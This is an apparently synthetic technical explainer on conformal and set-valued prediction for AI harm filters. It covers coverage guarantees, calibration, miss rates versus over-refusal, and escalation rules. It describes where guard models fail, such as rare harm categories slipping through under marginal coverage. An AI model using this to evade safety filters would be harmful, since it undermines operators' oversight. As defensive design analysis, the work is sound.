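# Set-valued filters for harmful requests: guaranteed coverage, missed harm and over-refusal

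## How a coverage guarantee works and how the sets are kept small

A harm filter decides whether an AI system, such as a chatbot, should answer or refuse a user's request. It relies on a guard model, a classifier, often itself a language model, that judges whether a request is harmful. The guard model typically assigns a probability to each possible label, such as "benign" or "weapons". A single-label filter acts on one label and discards the rest of this information. A set-valued filter outputs every label that remains plausible. Its coverage is the probability that the set contains the true label. The operator, meaning whoever runs the filter, chooses this probability in advance.

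A filter can reach 100% coverage by outputting every label for every request, but its output is then useless. The harder problem is to output as few labels as possible at a given coverage.

### The smallest sets

Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016), in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*, answer this question for the case where each input has exactly one true label. Write X for a request, Y for its true label and H(X) for the set that the filter outputs. They minimise the average number of labels in the set, E|H(X)|, subject to

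P(Y ∈ H(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

where α is the error rate that the operator will tolerate. They begin with an ideal case, in which someone knows the true probability p(y | x) of every label y for every request x.

The best rule is then to keep every label whose probability is at least t, with the same t for all requests and all labels. Each label kept for a request adds one to the size of that request's set and p(y | x) to the probability that the set contains the true label. If a filter leaves out a label with probability 0.40 on one request and keeps a label with probability 0.10 on another, equally common request, swapping the two raises coverage without changing the average set size. Only a threshold rule leaves no such swaps to make. (Formally, this is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about the most powerful statistical tests.) The threshold t is chosen so that the true label's probability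 falls below it in a fraction α of requests.

The guarantee is marginal coverage, an average over all requests, harmless and harmful together, so it can hide low coverage of a rare class. Sadinle and colleagues give an example with two classes, the first of which makes up 95% of cases. A single measurement is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 in both classes, and its mean is −1 in the first class and 1 in the second. At a probability threshold of 0.5, total coverage is about 96%, but coverage is 99% for the common class and 32% for the rare one. In most harm filters, harmful requests would be the rare class.

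The remedy is class-conditional coverage, which holds separately for the requests of each true label. Each label y has its own error rate and threshold. The average set size is the sum, over labels, of how often each label appears in a set, so the problem splits into one problem per label, and the same lemma solves each. Sadinle and colleagues also prove that these thresholds minimise the chance that a label appears in a set when it is false.

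Requiring the same coverage for every class can make the sets larger, though. In the two-class example, requiring 95% coverage for each class lowers the threshold for the rare class to about 0.014 and raises the threshold for the common class to about 0.84. About 31% of cases then receive both labels.

These optimal rules can produce empty sets, because they keep no label when none reaches its threshold. Minimising the average size encourages this, since once the easy requests have provided enough coverage, outputting nothing for a hard one keeps the average lowest. With a single threshold and K labels, empty sets can occur only if the threshold is above 1/K, since some label always has a probability of at least 1/K. With a separate threshold for each label, the thresholds must add up to more than 1. Empty sets therefore occur mostly when coverage targets are modest and classes are well separated.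 In a three-class example, Sadinle and colleagues find a region of empty sets at 80% coverage per class and a smaller one at 90%. At 95% there are no empty sets, and the region where labels overlap has grown.

A filter needs a rule for requests whose set is empty. The simplest repair fills the set with the most probable label. Sadinle and colleagues show that the resulting average size exceeds the best achievable without empty sets by at most the share of sets that were empty. Their other repair lowers the thresholds a little at a time, always choosing the one that adds least to the average size, until the thresholds sum to 1 or less. They prefer it where finding ambiguous cases matters, as it surely does in a harm filter. Requests with empty sets can be among the most ambiguous, and filling in a single label hides that. Both repairs only add labels, so neither can reduce coverage.

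### Split conformal prediction

In practice nobody knows the true probabilities. The operator has only the guard model's estimates, which may be poor, so it cannot rely on them to choose the right threshold. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed from the late 1990s, uses labelled data to set the threshold instead. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) describes the most widely used version, split conformal prediction. This version needs a calibration sample of n labelled requests that the guard model did not see in training. The procedure has four steps.

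1. For each calibration request, compute a score: 1 minus the probability that the guard model gave to the true label. A high score means that the model was badly wrong.
2. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest.
3. Take the score with rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call this score q.
4. For a new request, keep every label whose probability is at least 1 − q.

With n = 99 and α = 0.1, the rank is 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th score is 0.85, the filter keeps every label with a probability of at least 0.15. For a request that the guard model scores as benign 0.48, weapons 0.30, violence 0.17 and other 0.05, the filter outputs the set {benign, weapons, violence}. A filter that acts on the top label would have recorded only "benign".

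Kuchibhotla and Berk (2021), in *Nested Conformal Prediction Sets for Classification with Applications to Probation Data*, describe the same problem in a setting where the personal stakes are higher. They forecast whether people on probation will have no arrest, an arrest for a nonviolent crime or an arrest for a violent crime. If the estimated probabilities are 0.45, 0.42 and 0.13, a top-label rule forecasts "no arrest" and doesn't show that the first two outcomes are nearly tied. A classifier that can abstain would flag the case as uncertain, but a set also shows which outcomes are plausible. Accordingly, Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2021), in the survey *Set-valued classification*, treat abstaining classifiers as a special, less flexible case of set-valued ones.

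The set contains a new request's true label exactly when that label's score is no higher than the 90th calibration score. If the new request is of the same kind as the 99 calibration requests, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the combined 100 scores (leaving ties aside). The chance that it is no higher than the 90th calibration score is therefore exactly 90 in 100, so coverage is 90%.

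The rank formula uses n + 1 because the new request is ranked too. With n = 100 and a 90% target, taking the 90th score would give coverage of only 90/101, or about 89.1%, so the formula uses the 91st. For any n, if no scores are tied, coverage is at least 1 − α and exceeds it by at most 1/(n + 1).

### Exchangeability, not calibrated probabilities

This guarantee does not depend on the quality of the guard model's probabilities. The proof above uses a "calibration sample", which is a set of labelled examples for choosing a threshold. Despite the similar term, it does not require the probabilities to be "calibrated", which means that they match observed frequencies, so that labels given 70% are right 70% of the time.

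The proof requires the calibration requests and the live request to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one fixed source satisfy this. To preserve exchangeability, the calibration sample must also stay out of training. A model tends to do better on examples it has already seen, so scores from training requests would run lower than scores from fresh ones, and the ranks would no longer be equally likely.

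Kuchibhotla and Berk defend the assumption for records of 102,555 people who began probation between 2009 and 2013. They argue that no major change in law or procedure altered the mix of offenders in that period. Courts also tried cases one at a time, before many different judges, so one person's sentence arguably didn't affect another's. Kuchibhotla and Berk then split the records at random into two halves, which guarantees that the halves are exchangeable with each other. The split doesn't show that people sentenced in later years resemble those in the records. That depends on the argument about law and procedure. An operator of a harm filter would need a similar argument about future requests, which is harder to make when users change their wording to get past the filter.

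One effect of bad probabilities is larger sets. Angelopoulos and Bates consider the extreme case in which the scores are random noise. The guarantee still holds, but the sets are then random samples of the labels, large enough to reach the target coverage. With ten labels and 90% coverage, that means about nine labels per request. Errors that preserve the order of the scores don't change the sets. For example, a guard model might exaggerate by passing every probability through the same increasing function. The sets depend on how well the model ranks plausible labels above implausible ones, both within a request and across requests.

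The second drawback is that coverage can be uneven across different kinds of requests. For example, a guard model might give "benign" a probability of 0.97 on some family of requests when only 80% of them are benign. The set for these requests will usually be {benign}, which contains the correct label 80% of the time. Coverage across all requests can still average 90%, because it is higher on other requests.

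Another method does need calibrated probabilities. It adds labels from the most probable downwards until their total probability reaches at least 1 − α. For the request in the worked example, the total goes from 0.48 to 0.78 to 0.95, passing 0.90 at the third label. This happens to give the same set as before. *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage* (Romano, Sesia and Candès, 2020) shows that, with the true probabilities, this rule would give the smallest sets with the stated coverage for every input, not merely on average. With estimated probabilities, it has no guarantee. In the family of requests just described, the method would stop at "benign", since 0.97 already exceeds 0.90, and nothing in the procedure would correct the mistake.

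In *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2020) call this method "naive" and confirm that it misses its target on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Romano and colleagues had already introduced a fix, which is to choose the cut-off using held-out examples. If sets whose probabilities add up to 93% contain the true label for 90% of those examples, an operator who wants 90% coverage sets the cut-off at 93%. This is conformal prediction again with a different score, the total probability of all labels from the most likely down to and including the true one. The coverage guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate.

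The model's probabilities still affect the size of the sets. For one image classifier, the sets adjusted to reach 90% coverage on ImageNet had an average of 19 labels. They were this large because the network gives hundreds of unlikely labels tiny probabilities, which rank them in a more or less random order. If a few per cent of true labels are ranked far down, any cut-off that includes them also includes many other labels. Angelopoulos and colleagues added a penalty for each label beyond the first few, which reduced the average to 2 and kept the coverage intact. A filter with a dozen harm categories has far fewer unlikely labels, so the problem should be smaller and the penalty less useful.

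Cumulative sums are useful because a plain threshold, which gives the smallest sets, does so partly by covering hard inputs less often. Cauchois, Gupta and Duchi (2020) write in *Knowing what you know* that standard conformal methods gain good coverage of easy examples by giving up coverage of harder ones. Romano and colleagues tested this on simulated data with ten classes and a 90% target, measuring coverage on the worst-covered slice of inputs. The plain threshold fell clearly short on that slice even with the true probabilities. The cumulative method held 90% with the true probabilities and fell slightly short with those of a random forest (a classifier that averages many decision trees). Its sets were slightly larger in exchange for this better coverage, so average set size alone is a poor way to choose between the methods.

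Sadinle and colleagues cite a proof that, for continuous inputs, only the useless filter that always outputs every label can guarantee coverage for each individual input without assumptions about the data. A filter can still guarantee coverage for each true label, however, and this guarantee probably matters most for a harm filter.

### How many examples each category needs

To get class-conditional coverage, the operator sorts the calibration sample by true label and runs the procedure separately in each group, so each label has its own q. The filter doesn't need to know the true label of a live request, because it tries every label and keeps those whose score is no higher than that label's q. If the true label is "weapons", coverage depends only on the comparison with the q for "weapons", and the argument about ranks applies within the "weapons" group.

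Each category needs a minimum number of labelled examples. The procedure picks the score with rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, and with too few examples this rank exceeds n, so no such score exists. The threshold is then infinite and the label goes into every set, as Angelopoulos and Bates explain. To avoid this, n must be at least 1/α − 1, which is 19 examples per category for an error rate of 5% and 99 for an error rate of 1%. With 18 examples at 5%, the rank would be 19 × 0.95 = 18.05, rounded up to 19, and there is no 19th score. A filter with twelve harm categories and a 1% error rate for each therefore needs at least 1,188 labelled harmful requests, 99 in each category, and the rare categories will be the hardest to fill.

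Using only these minimum numbers of examples is unwise. With exactly 19 examples at 5%, the threshold is the highest of the 19 scores, so a single unusual or mislabelled request can determine it.

The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration samples the operator might have drawn, so coverage for the one actually drawn may be higher or lower. Angelopoulos and Bates show that coverage for a fixed sample follows a Beta distribution with parameters n + 1 − l and l, where l is (n + 1)α rounded down. For n = 1,000 and α = 0.1, coverage typically lands between 88% and 92%. For n = 19 and α = 0.05, average coverage is still 95%, but the probability that it is below 90% is 0.9 to the power 19, or about 13.5%. Roughly one operator in seven would therefore, by chance, be running a filter with more than twice the stated error rate. The same is true for n = 99 and α = 0.01. With α = 0.05,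 raising n from 19 to 199 cuts the standard deviation of coverage from nearly 5 percentage points to about 1.5.

Operators can instead ask for a stronger guarantee that holds with high probability for their particular calibration sample. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) extends such guarantees to calibration samples that grow over time, so operators can keep adding labelled requests and updating the threshold. This suits deployed filters better than a fixed sample does, because they accumulate data as they run.

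### Requests with several true labels

Everything so far assumes that each request has exactly one true label, but many harmful requests have several. A request for help building a bomb to kill a neighbour belongs under both "weapons" and "violence". Chzhen and colleagues warn that people often confuse this multi-label setting with set-valued classification, since both produce sets. In the multi-label setting, several labels are true at once and their probabilities can sum to more than 1, whereas in set-valued classification only one label is true and the set represents uncertainty about which.

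One option is to require the set to cover all the true labels together. Separate guarantees for each label do not achieve this, because the errors add up. Cauchois and colleagues note that with K labels and an error rate of α for each, joint coverage is only guaranteed to be at least 1 − Kα, which is 50% for ten labels at 5% each. Listing plausible combinations of labels instead of individual labels is correct in principle, but ten labels have 1,024 combinations.

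Cauchois and colleagues propose a pair of label sets. The outer set contains all the true labels and the inner set contains only true labels, and both statements hold together with probability at least 1 − α. In its simplest form, the method uses one threshold for each set, both calibrated on held-out examples. Suppose the inner threshold is 0.7 and the outer threshold is 0.1, and a request scores 0.8 for weapons, 0.5 for violence and 0.02 for drugs. Weapons goes into both sets, drugs into neither, and violence into the outer set only, which means that label remains in doubt.

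The construction works badly when labels exclude one another. In the worst case, the plausible combinations are exactly the K single labels. The inner set is then empty and the outer set contains every label, so the pair is uninformative. "Benign" excludes every harm category by definition, so a harm filter that treats it as one more label risks this problem. It seems better to treat "benign" as the absence of all harm labels.

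The other option is to allow partial misses and limit their average size. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) does this by replacing the yes-or-no question of coverage with a loss, here the share of a request's true labels that the set leaves out. If a request has three true labels and the set contains two, the loss is one third, whereas the all-or-nothing standard would count it as a complete failure. The method guarantees that the average loss is at most α.

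The method looks for the smallest sets that satisfy

(n × average loss on the calibration sample + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where B is the largest possible loss, here 1. In other words, the operator pretends that the sample contains one extra request with the worst possible outcome. For α = 0.1 and n = 1,000, this means aiming for a measured loss of 0.0991 instead of 0.1. The correction is tiny but necessary. As *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, simply picking the threshold at which the measured loss meets the limit does not control the true loss, because the measurement fluctuates from sample to sample.

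The proof resembles the argument about ranks. Suppose the operator could also see the live request's loss, and chose a threshold at which the average loss over all n + 1 requests is at most α. By exchangeability, the live request is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss is at most α. The actual method uses the largest possible loss for the live request, so its sets are at least as large. Larger sets never miss more labels, so the bound still holds. With a loss of 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the method reduces to split conformal prediction.

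Angelopoulos and colleagues tested it on a collection of photographs covering 80 kinds of object, often with several kinds in one image. They ran 1,000 random splits, each with 4,000 images for calibration and 1,000 for testing. With a limit of 0.1, the average share of missed objects was 0.0996, with a standard deviation of 0.0052. This average is very close to the limit, but random splits of one dataset are exchangeable by design.

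Unlike a photograph full of objects, a harmless request has no true harm labels, so the share missed is zero divided by zero. If the operator counts that as zero and 95% of requests are harmless, the average loss cannot exceed 5% even when the filter misses every harm label, so a 5% limit guarantees nothing. The operator should calibrate on harmful requests alone, so that the limit applies to them.

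### Limiting false labels instead

All these guarantees restrict what the set leaves out, but none limits how many false labels it includes. On hard requests, a set can therefore contain many false labels while its coverage remains perfect. In *Conformal Prediction Sets with Limited False Positives*, Fisch, Schuster and colleagues (2022) instead let the operator fix a limit k on the expected number of false labels per set. Their method is designed to include as many true labels as possible within that limit. A stricter variant limits the probability that a set contains more than k false labels. Their leading example is drug discovery, where a laboratory must test every candidate compound on the list and false candidates use up the budget.

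The method adds labels one at a time, starting with the most probable. A second model estimates how many of the labels collected so far are false, and the method stops when the estimate passes a threshold. The guarantee holds even if the estimate is wrong, because the threshold is set using the calibration sample, but it again depends on exchangeability. The method also works for inputs with no true labels, such as harmless requests, for which every harm label is false. If the average number of false labels per request is kept to at most k = 0.05, at most one request in twenty can have any false labels, because each such request adds at least one to the total.

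This guarantee sets no minimum on how many true labels the set includes. Fisch and colleagues accept that some will be missing, which is often fine in drug discovery because one effective compound may be enough.

In general, an operator cannot simply demand both limits at once. One technical obstacle arises with limits on precision, the share of labels in the set that are true. Adding a label can raise or lower precision, so the loss no longer moves in one direction as sets grow, and Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that conformal risk control can then fail by an arbitrary margin. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) offers a corrected procedure. In a synthetic multi-label test with a limit of 0.15, the procedure held the average loss to 0.128 with sets averaging 0.64 labels, compared with 1.07 labels for an older workaround. With an average of 0.64, at least 36% of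 the sets must have been empty.

Lowering the threshold adds both true and false labels to the set. Whether any threshold can keep enough true labels and few enough false ones depends on how well the guard model separates them, and no calibration method can make up for poor separation.

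## What the guarantee implies for missed and refused requests

A coverage guarantee concerns labels, but a harm filter must answer or refuse each request. Wang and Dobriban (2026) write in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* that "coverage by itself does not specify how to act". The same sets can produce very different error rates, depending on the rule that turns a set into an action.

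### Three rules for acting on a set

The miss rate is the share of harmful requests that the filter lets through, and the false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Some filters can also escalate a request by sending it to a person or a stronger model, or by asking the user a clarifying question. Escalation is an obvious choice when the filter returns a mixed set, one that contains "benign" and at least one harm category.

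Suppose that each request has one true label and that the filter has class-conditional coverage with the same error rate α for every label, including "benign". Three simple rules then have these consequences:

| Rule | Answers if | Refuses if | Escalates if | Miss rate | False refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no harm category is in the set | any harm category is in the set | never | at most α | no limit |
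| B | "benign" is in the set | "benign" is absent | never | no limit | at most α |
| C | the set is exactly {benign} | "benign" is absent | the set is mixed | at most α before review | at most α before review |

These limits follow from the definition of coverage, not from a published paper on harm filters. Under rule A, the filter misses a weapons request only if the set contains no harm category. The set omits "weapons" for at most a fraction α of weapons requests, so the filter misses at most that fraction. The real miss rate is often lower, because a set that contains "violence" but not "weapons" still leads to a refusal.

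The coverage guarantee does not limit false refusals under rule A. A harmless request is covered as long as its set includes "benign", even if the set also includes five harm categories. A filter that outputs every label for every request therefore has perfect coverage and refuses every request. Smaller sets help, but false refusals can still add up when there are many harm categories. If each of twelve harm categories wrongly appears in the sets of 1% of harmless requests, rule A can refuse up to 12% of them.

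Under rule B, the filter refuses a harmless request only if "benign" is missing from its set, which happens for at most a fraction α of harmless requests. The filter that outputs every label now answers every request, including all the harmful ones.

Rule C uses the guarantee for both harmful and harmless requests. It answers a weapons request immediately only if the set is {benign}, and it refuses a harmless request immediately only if the set omits "benign". Both are coverage errors because the set lacks the true label. Rule C escalates all other requests, and the guarantee does not limit the escalation rate. A filter that always outputs every label meets the guarantee but escalates every request.

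In the two-class example of Sadinle and colleagues, suppose the class centred on −1 is harmless requests and the class centred on 1 is harmful ones, with 95% coverage for each. Rule A then misses 5% of harmful requests and refuses 36% of harmless ones. Rule B misses 36% of harmful requests and refuses 5% of harmless ones. Rule C misses 5% of harmful requests, refuses 5% of harmless ones, and escalates 31% of each.

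Reviewers can also make mistakes on the requests escalated to them. If they wrongly clear a fraction r of the harmful ones, the final miss rate in this example is 5% + 31% × r. A filter with a single cutoff halfway between the classes would miss 16% of harmful requests and refuse 16% of harmless ones without any review. Escalation improves on both figures only if reviewers err on fewer than about 35% of the ambiguous requests in each class, which is the halfway cutoff's error rate on the same requests.

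The filter also needs a rule for empty sets. An empty set never contains the true label, so the guarantee already counts it as an error, and the limits in the table hold whatever the filter does with the request. For a two-class problem, *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints* (2026) allows points that fit neither class's region to be assigned to class 0 without affecting the guarantees.

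If a request's prediction set is empty, rule A, read literally, answers the request because the set contains no harm category, while rules B and C refuse it. Answering seems unwise, and escalation is the safer choice, because empty sets can come from anomalies that fit none of the known classes, as Sadinle and colleagues note, and a new kind of attack might be such an anomaly. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026), which gives each action its own set of plausible outcomes, counts an empty set as the best possible outcome. That is convenient in a proof, but in a harm filter it would make an action look ideal when the guard model recognises nothing.

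Sadinle and colleagues show that when the only labels are "benign" and "harmful", the optimal sets never include empty sets alongside sets containing both labels. An operator who sees empty sets can therefore lower the error rates.

### Rare harm defeats marginal coverage

The limits in the table depend on class-conditional coverage. Marginal coverage, the average over all traffic, can fail to limit missed harm when harmful requests are rare. Suppose 2% of requests are harmful and the operator asks for 95% marginal coverage. A filter that outputs {benign} for every request has 98% coverage but misses every harmful request under all three rules.

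More generally, under rules A and C, a marginal error rate of α guarantees only that the miss rate is at most α divided by the harmful share of traffic. Here that limit is 5% divided by 2%, or 250%, which is meaningless because a miss rate can't exceed 100%. To guarantee a miss rate of at most 5% in this way, the operator would need 99.9% coverage. The required coverage would also change whenever the harmful share did, for example during a wave of attacks.

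The rule that gives the smallest sets comes close to outputting {benign} every time. If harmful requests make up 2% of traffic in the two-class example, the smallest sets with 95% marginal coverage contain the harmful label for only about 2% of harmful requests. Many of the remaining sets are empty. If the filter fills each empty set with the most probable label, marginal coverage rises to 98%, but the filter still misses 83% of harmful requests.

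### No filter beats a cutoff on the total probability of harm

If the filter can only answer or refuse, it divides requests into those two groups, whatever sets it computes first. The operator wants the division with the fewest false refusals at a given miss rate. Tian and Feng (2021), in *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning*, describe the general problem of minimising one kind of error while limiting another. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, state it for harm filters, where the goal is to let through as many harmless requests as possible while missing at most a fraction α of attacks.

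The Neyman–Pearson lemma gives the solution. The best filter refuses a request x if the ratio

p(x | harmful) / p(x | harmless)

is above some cutoff, so it refuses requests that are much more typical of harmful traffic than of harmless traffic. This ratio rises with the total probability of harm, 1 − p(benign | x). A cutoff on that total therefore gives the fewest false refusals at any miss rate (with random choices for requests exactly at the cutoff, if necessary). No set-valued filter can do better if both use the same true probabilities.

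Rule A can do worse, because it can answer one request and refuse another that is less likely to be harmful. Suppose the filter keeps every label with a probability of at least 0.15. If a request has a probability of 0.5 for "benign" and 0.1 for each of five harm categories, its set is {benign} and the filter answers it, although it is as likely to be harmful as not. If another request has a probability of 0.8 for "benign" and 0.2 for one harm category, its set contains both labels and the filter refuses it.

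Out of 100 requests of each kind, rule A misses 50 harmful requests and refuses 80 harmless ones. If the filter instead refused the first kind and answered the second, it would miss only 20 harmful requests and refuse only 50 harmless ones. Rule C would not fix this either, because it also answers the first kind immediately.

Rule A fails here because it tests each category separately, while the risk is spread over five categories. Its decisions therefore depend on how finely the operator divides harm. If a request has a probability of 0.2 for "weapons" and the operator splits this category into "firearms" and "explosives", each may get 0.1 and drop out of the set. Recalibrating for each new category restores the guarantee by lowering the cutoffs, which may cause more false refusals.

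Rule B avoids the problem because, with sets of this kind, it is already a cutoff on the total probability of harm. "Benign" is in the set exactly when that total is low enough for the probability of "benign" to reach its cutoff, so the harm labels don't affect the decision. The rule's miss rate has no limit only because the operator calibrated the cutoff on harmless requests. Calibrating it on harmful requests instead gives the filter a recall floor, a guaranteed minimum share of harmful requests that it does not pass as harmless.

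The cutoff on total harm also needs less data, because the minimum number of labelled examples applies to all harmful requests together instead of to each category. However, it does not protect individual categories. A filter can meet an overall limit of 1% while missing every request in a category that makes up 0.5% of harmful traffic.

None of this justifies acting on the most probable label, because a filter that does so can answer a request that is more likely harmful than not. Suppose a request has a probability of 0.40 for "benign" and 0.20 for each of three harm categories. The filter answers because "benign" is the top label, although the total probability of harm is 0.60. With a cutoff of 0.15, a set-valued filter includes all four labels, so rule A refuses the request and rule C escalates it. This is an advantage over the common top-label design, but a filter that adds the three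 harm probabilities and refuses above 0.5 would also catch the request.

The lemma also assumes true probabilities, and guard models only produce estimates. Suppose a guard model gives each of twelve harm categories a probability of 0.02 on harmless requests, for a total of 0.24. It gives a dangerous request 0.20 for "weapons" and zero for everything else. A cutoff on the total cannot refuse the dangerous request without also refusing the harmless ones, but a cutoff of 0.15 on each label can.

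In principle, a better single score is still available, namely the actual share of harmful requests among those that receive the same outputs from the guard model. By the same lemma, no rule based on those outputs can beat a cutoff on that share. However, the operator would have to learn the share from labelled data, and with little data a set may be the better approximation. Only experiments can show whether the learned score or the set works better for a particular guard model.

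### What a weighted score would also deliver

The lemma covers only two actions and one overall miss rate. Operators also want escalation, stricter limits for some categories and different policies for different customers. This is a fair argument for using sets, although a single score can provide much of what operators want.

Escalation needs only two cutoffs on the total probability of harm. The filter answers below the lower one, refuses above the upper one and escalates in between. The theorem of Sadinle and colleagues, applied to the labels "benign" and "harmful", implies that this design escalates the fewest requests for given limits on the two immediate error rates. *Learning Confidence Sets using Support Vector Machines* (2018) sets up the same problem, with two definite regions and an ambiguous one between them. Splitting harm into more categories cannot reduce escalation further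 if the probabilities are correct and the operator limits only the overall miss rate.

Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, built a three-way filter of this kind from one harmfulness score. For requests in the middle band, the language model writes an answer and the filter reviews it. At equal false refusal rates, this filter did only modestly better than a well-chosen single cutoff, and a test on held-out requests did not confirm the gain.

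Limits for individual categories require weights. Suppose that the operator wants the fewest false refusals while missing at most 1% of weapons requests and 10% of insults. The standard method for optimising under constraints (Lagrange multipliers) gives each category a weight, which grows as its limit becomes harder to meet. The best filter then refuses a request if

w₁p(harm 1 | x) + w₂p(harm 2 | x) + … > p(benign | x).

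If the filter multiplies the probability of "weapons" by 10 and that of "insults" by 1, it refuses a request with probabilities of 0.90 for "benign" and 0.10 for "weapons", because the weighted harm score of 1.0 exceeds 0.90. It answers a request with 0.80 for "benign" and 0.20 for "insults", because the harm score of 0.20 is below 0.80. Separate cutoffs for each label could produce the same two decisions. But at the same miss rate in every category, the best weighted sum never refuses more harmless requests than rule A.

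Tian and Feng prove a closely related result for classifiers that must name the correct class. They count labelling a weapons request "violence" as an error, while a filter that only answers or refuses treats both labels the same way. Their best classifier multiplies each label's probability by a weight and picks the label with the largest product, and their algorithms search for weights that meet the limits.

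They also warn that it may be impossible to meet limits on several classes at once. A harm filter can always meet a limit on misses by refusing everything, but it may not be able to meet a limit on false refusals too. Escalation removes this conflict because a filter can always escalate more requests, which is arguably a better reason for rule C than any reduction in errors. But this benefit comes from having a third action, which can be based on either a score or a set.

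Sets have a clearer advantage when customers have different policies. A security company may want a model that discusses hacking, which other customers prohibit. With class-conditional coverage, the operator can apply rule A to each customer's list of prohibited categories. The miss rate for every category on the list stays at or below α, whatever else is on it, so the operator can use one calibration for all customers. A summed score would need a new cutoff for each list, but recomputing cutoffs on the same labelled requests takes little work, so the advantage is mainly convenience. Both methods need a guard model that gives a probability for each category, not just a single "unsafe" score.

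Some guard models supply no usable score. Jawad and colleagues point out that many deployed filters return only a flag or a coarse severity level. Anthropic's Claude interface has no setting that returns token probabilities, and OpenAI's reasoning models reject requests for them. Without a score to threshold, an operator can't set a cutoff or construct a set. Jawad and colleagues instead write many versions of the guard model's instructions, test each on labelled attacks, and keep those whose miss rate is low enough with high confidence. From these, they choose the version that lets through the most harmless requests.

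### Fewer mixed sets

If mixed sets lead to escalation, an operator will want sets with one label wherever possible. Methods that minimise average size do not optimise for this directly, because they treat an increase from one label to two the same as an increase from five to six, although only the first makes the result ambiguous.

Wang, Sun and Dobriban (2025), in *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction*, minimise

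P(more than one label) + λ × average number of labels,

subject to marginal coverage, where λ is a weight that the operator chooses. They show that the sets that solve this problem always consist of the few most probable labels. As the coverage requirement tightens, a set can jump in size, because once it has paid the penalty for a second label, each further label costs only λ. In one simulated case with ten labels, the set goes directly from one label to seven. On image classification and multiple-choice questions, the method produced more one-label sets than standard methods, sometimes by over 20%, with little change in average size.

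A harm filter should minimise mixed sets, which contain both "benign" and a harmful label, rather than all sets with more than one label. The set {benign, violence} needs review, whereas {weapons, violence} leads to an immediate refusal. The two cutoffs on total harm already minimise mixed sets. Marginal coverage is also risky when most traffic is harmless, because the most probable label for a hard request will often be "benign", and a preference for single-label sets will then often favour {benign}. The method's score also works with separate calibration for each label, which a harm filter would need.

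Coverage figures can mislead when a system may decline to decide. *Learning Conformal Abstention Policies for Adaptive Risk Management* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) lets a model give one answer, give a set of answers or abstain, depending on two thresholds tuned by reinforcement learning. Its coverage measure credits abstentions that avoid a wrong answer, so a harm filter that escalated every request would score perfectly without deciding anything. The paper's 90% coverage is therefore not comparable to a recall floor.

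Once a request reaches a reviewer, the set can improve or worsen the reviewer's decision. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies systems that require a person to choose a label from the set. This can raise average accuracy, but a person who would have been right alone will be wrong if the set omits the true label. If removing wrong labels from a set that contains the true one never turns a person's correct answer into a wrong one, these are the only new errors, and they are at most as common as coverage errors. Nobody can test this assumption directly, because it compares two decisions by the same person on the same case. Under a weaker, testable assumption, the upper limit on new errors also includes cases in which the person alone would have been wrong and the set contains the true label.

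Straitouri and colleagues find a trade-off between accuracy and this kind of harm in two studies with human predictions. For escalated requests, it seems better to show reviewers the set as a hint and let them choose any label.

### Choosing the action from its consequences

Rules A, B and C do not account for how bad each error is. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) assigns a utility to every combination of action and true label. Its rule chooses the action whose lowest utility across the labels in the set is highest.

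Rules A and C are special cases. Suppose answering a harmless request is worth 1, refusing it 0.3, refusing a harmful request 0.8, and answering it 0. For the set {benign}, answering is best. For a mixed set, the worst case is 0 for answering and 0.3 for refusing, so the filter refuses, as in rule A. If escalation is available and always worth 0.6, it becomes the best choice for mixed sets and the other choices stay the same, which gives rule C. If review is so slow or expensive that escalation is worth only 0.2, the filter goes back to refusing mixed sets.

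Kiyani and colleagues prove that this cautious rule is optimal for a decision maker who promises a utility level for each case, must keep the promises with probability at least 1 − α, and wants them to be as high as possible on average. Someone who wants the best average outcome should use calibrated probabilities instead. For example, if a miss is 100 times as bad as a false refusal, the average loss is lowest when the filter refuses every request whose total probability of harm exceeds 1/101, which is again a cutoff on total harm.

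Rare harm also undermines the goal meant for cautious decision makers. If 2% of requests are harmful and α = 5%, a filter can answer every request and set the lower bound on utility at the maximum of 1 each time. That bound holds for 98% of requests, above the required 95%, and no filter can set a higher one. Answering every request without filtering is therefore optimal under this goal.

A related weakness is that an average guarantee can still hold when one action is dangerous, if many others are safe. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that requires coverage separately among the cases that receive each action. This is hard because the sets determine the actions, so changing the sets also changes which cases receive each action. The method uses a separate threshold for each action and corrects for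 this feedback. On two real datasets, its error rate for each action was well below those of earlier methods.

For a harm filter, the guarantee of Zhu and colleagues would mainly protect harmless users. Suppose the two-class example has 10,000 requests, 200 of them harmful, and uses rule C with 95% coverage for each class. The filter immediately refuses about 128 harmful requests and 490 harmless ones. Only 5% of harmless requests are refused, as the class coverage guarantees, but almost four in five refusals are mistakes. The review queue has an even smaller share of harmful requests, about 62 of 3,100. If the guarantee of Zhu and colleagues held for refusals, at least 95% of them would be correct. It would add little for answers, since a filter that answers every request is right 98% of the time.

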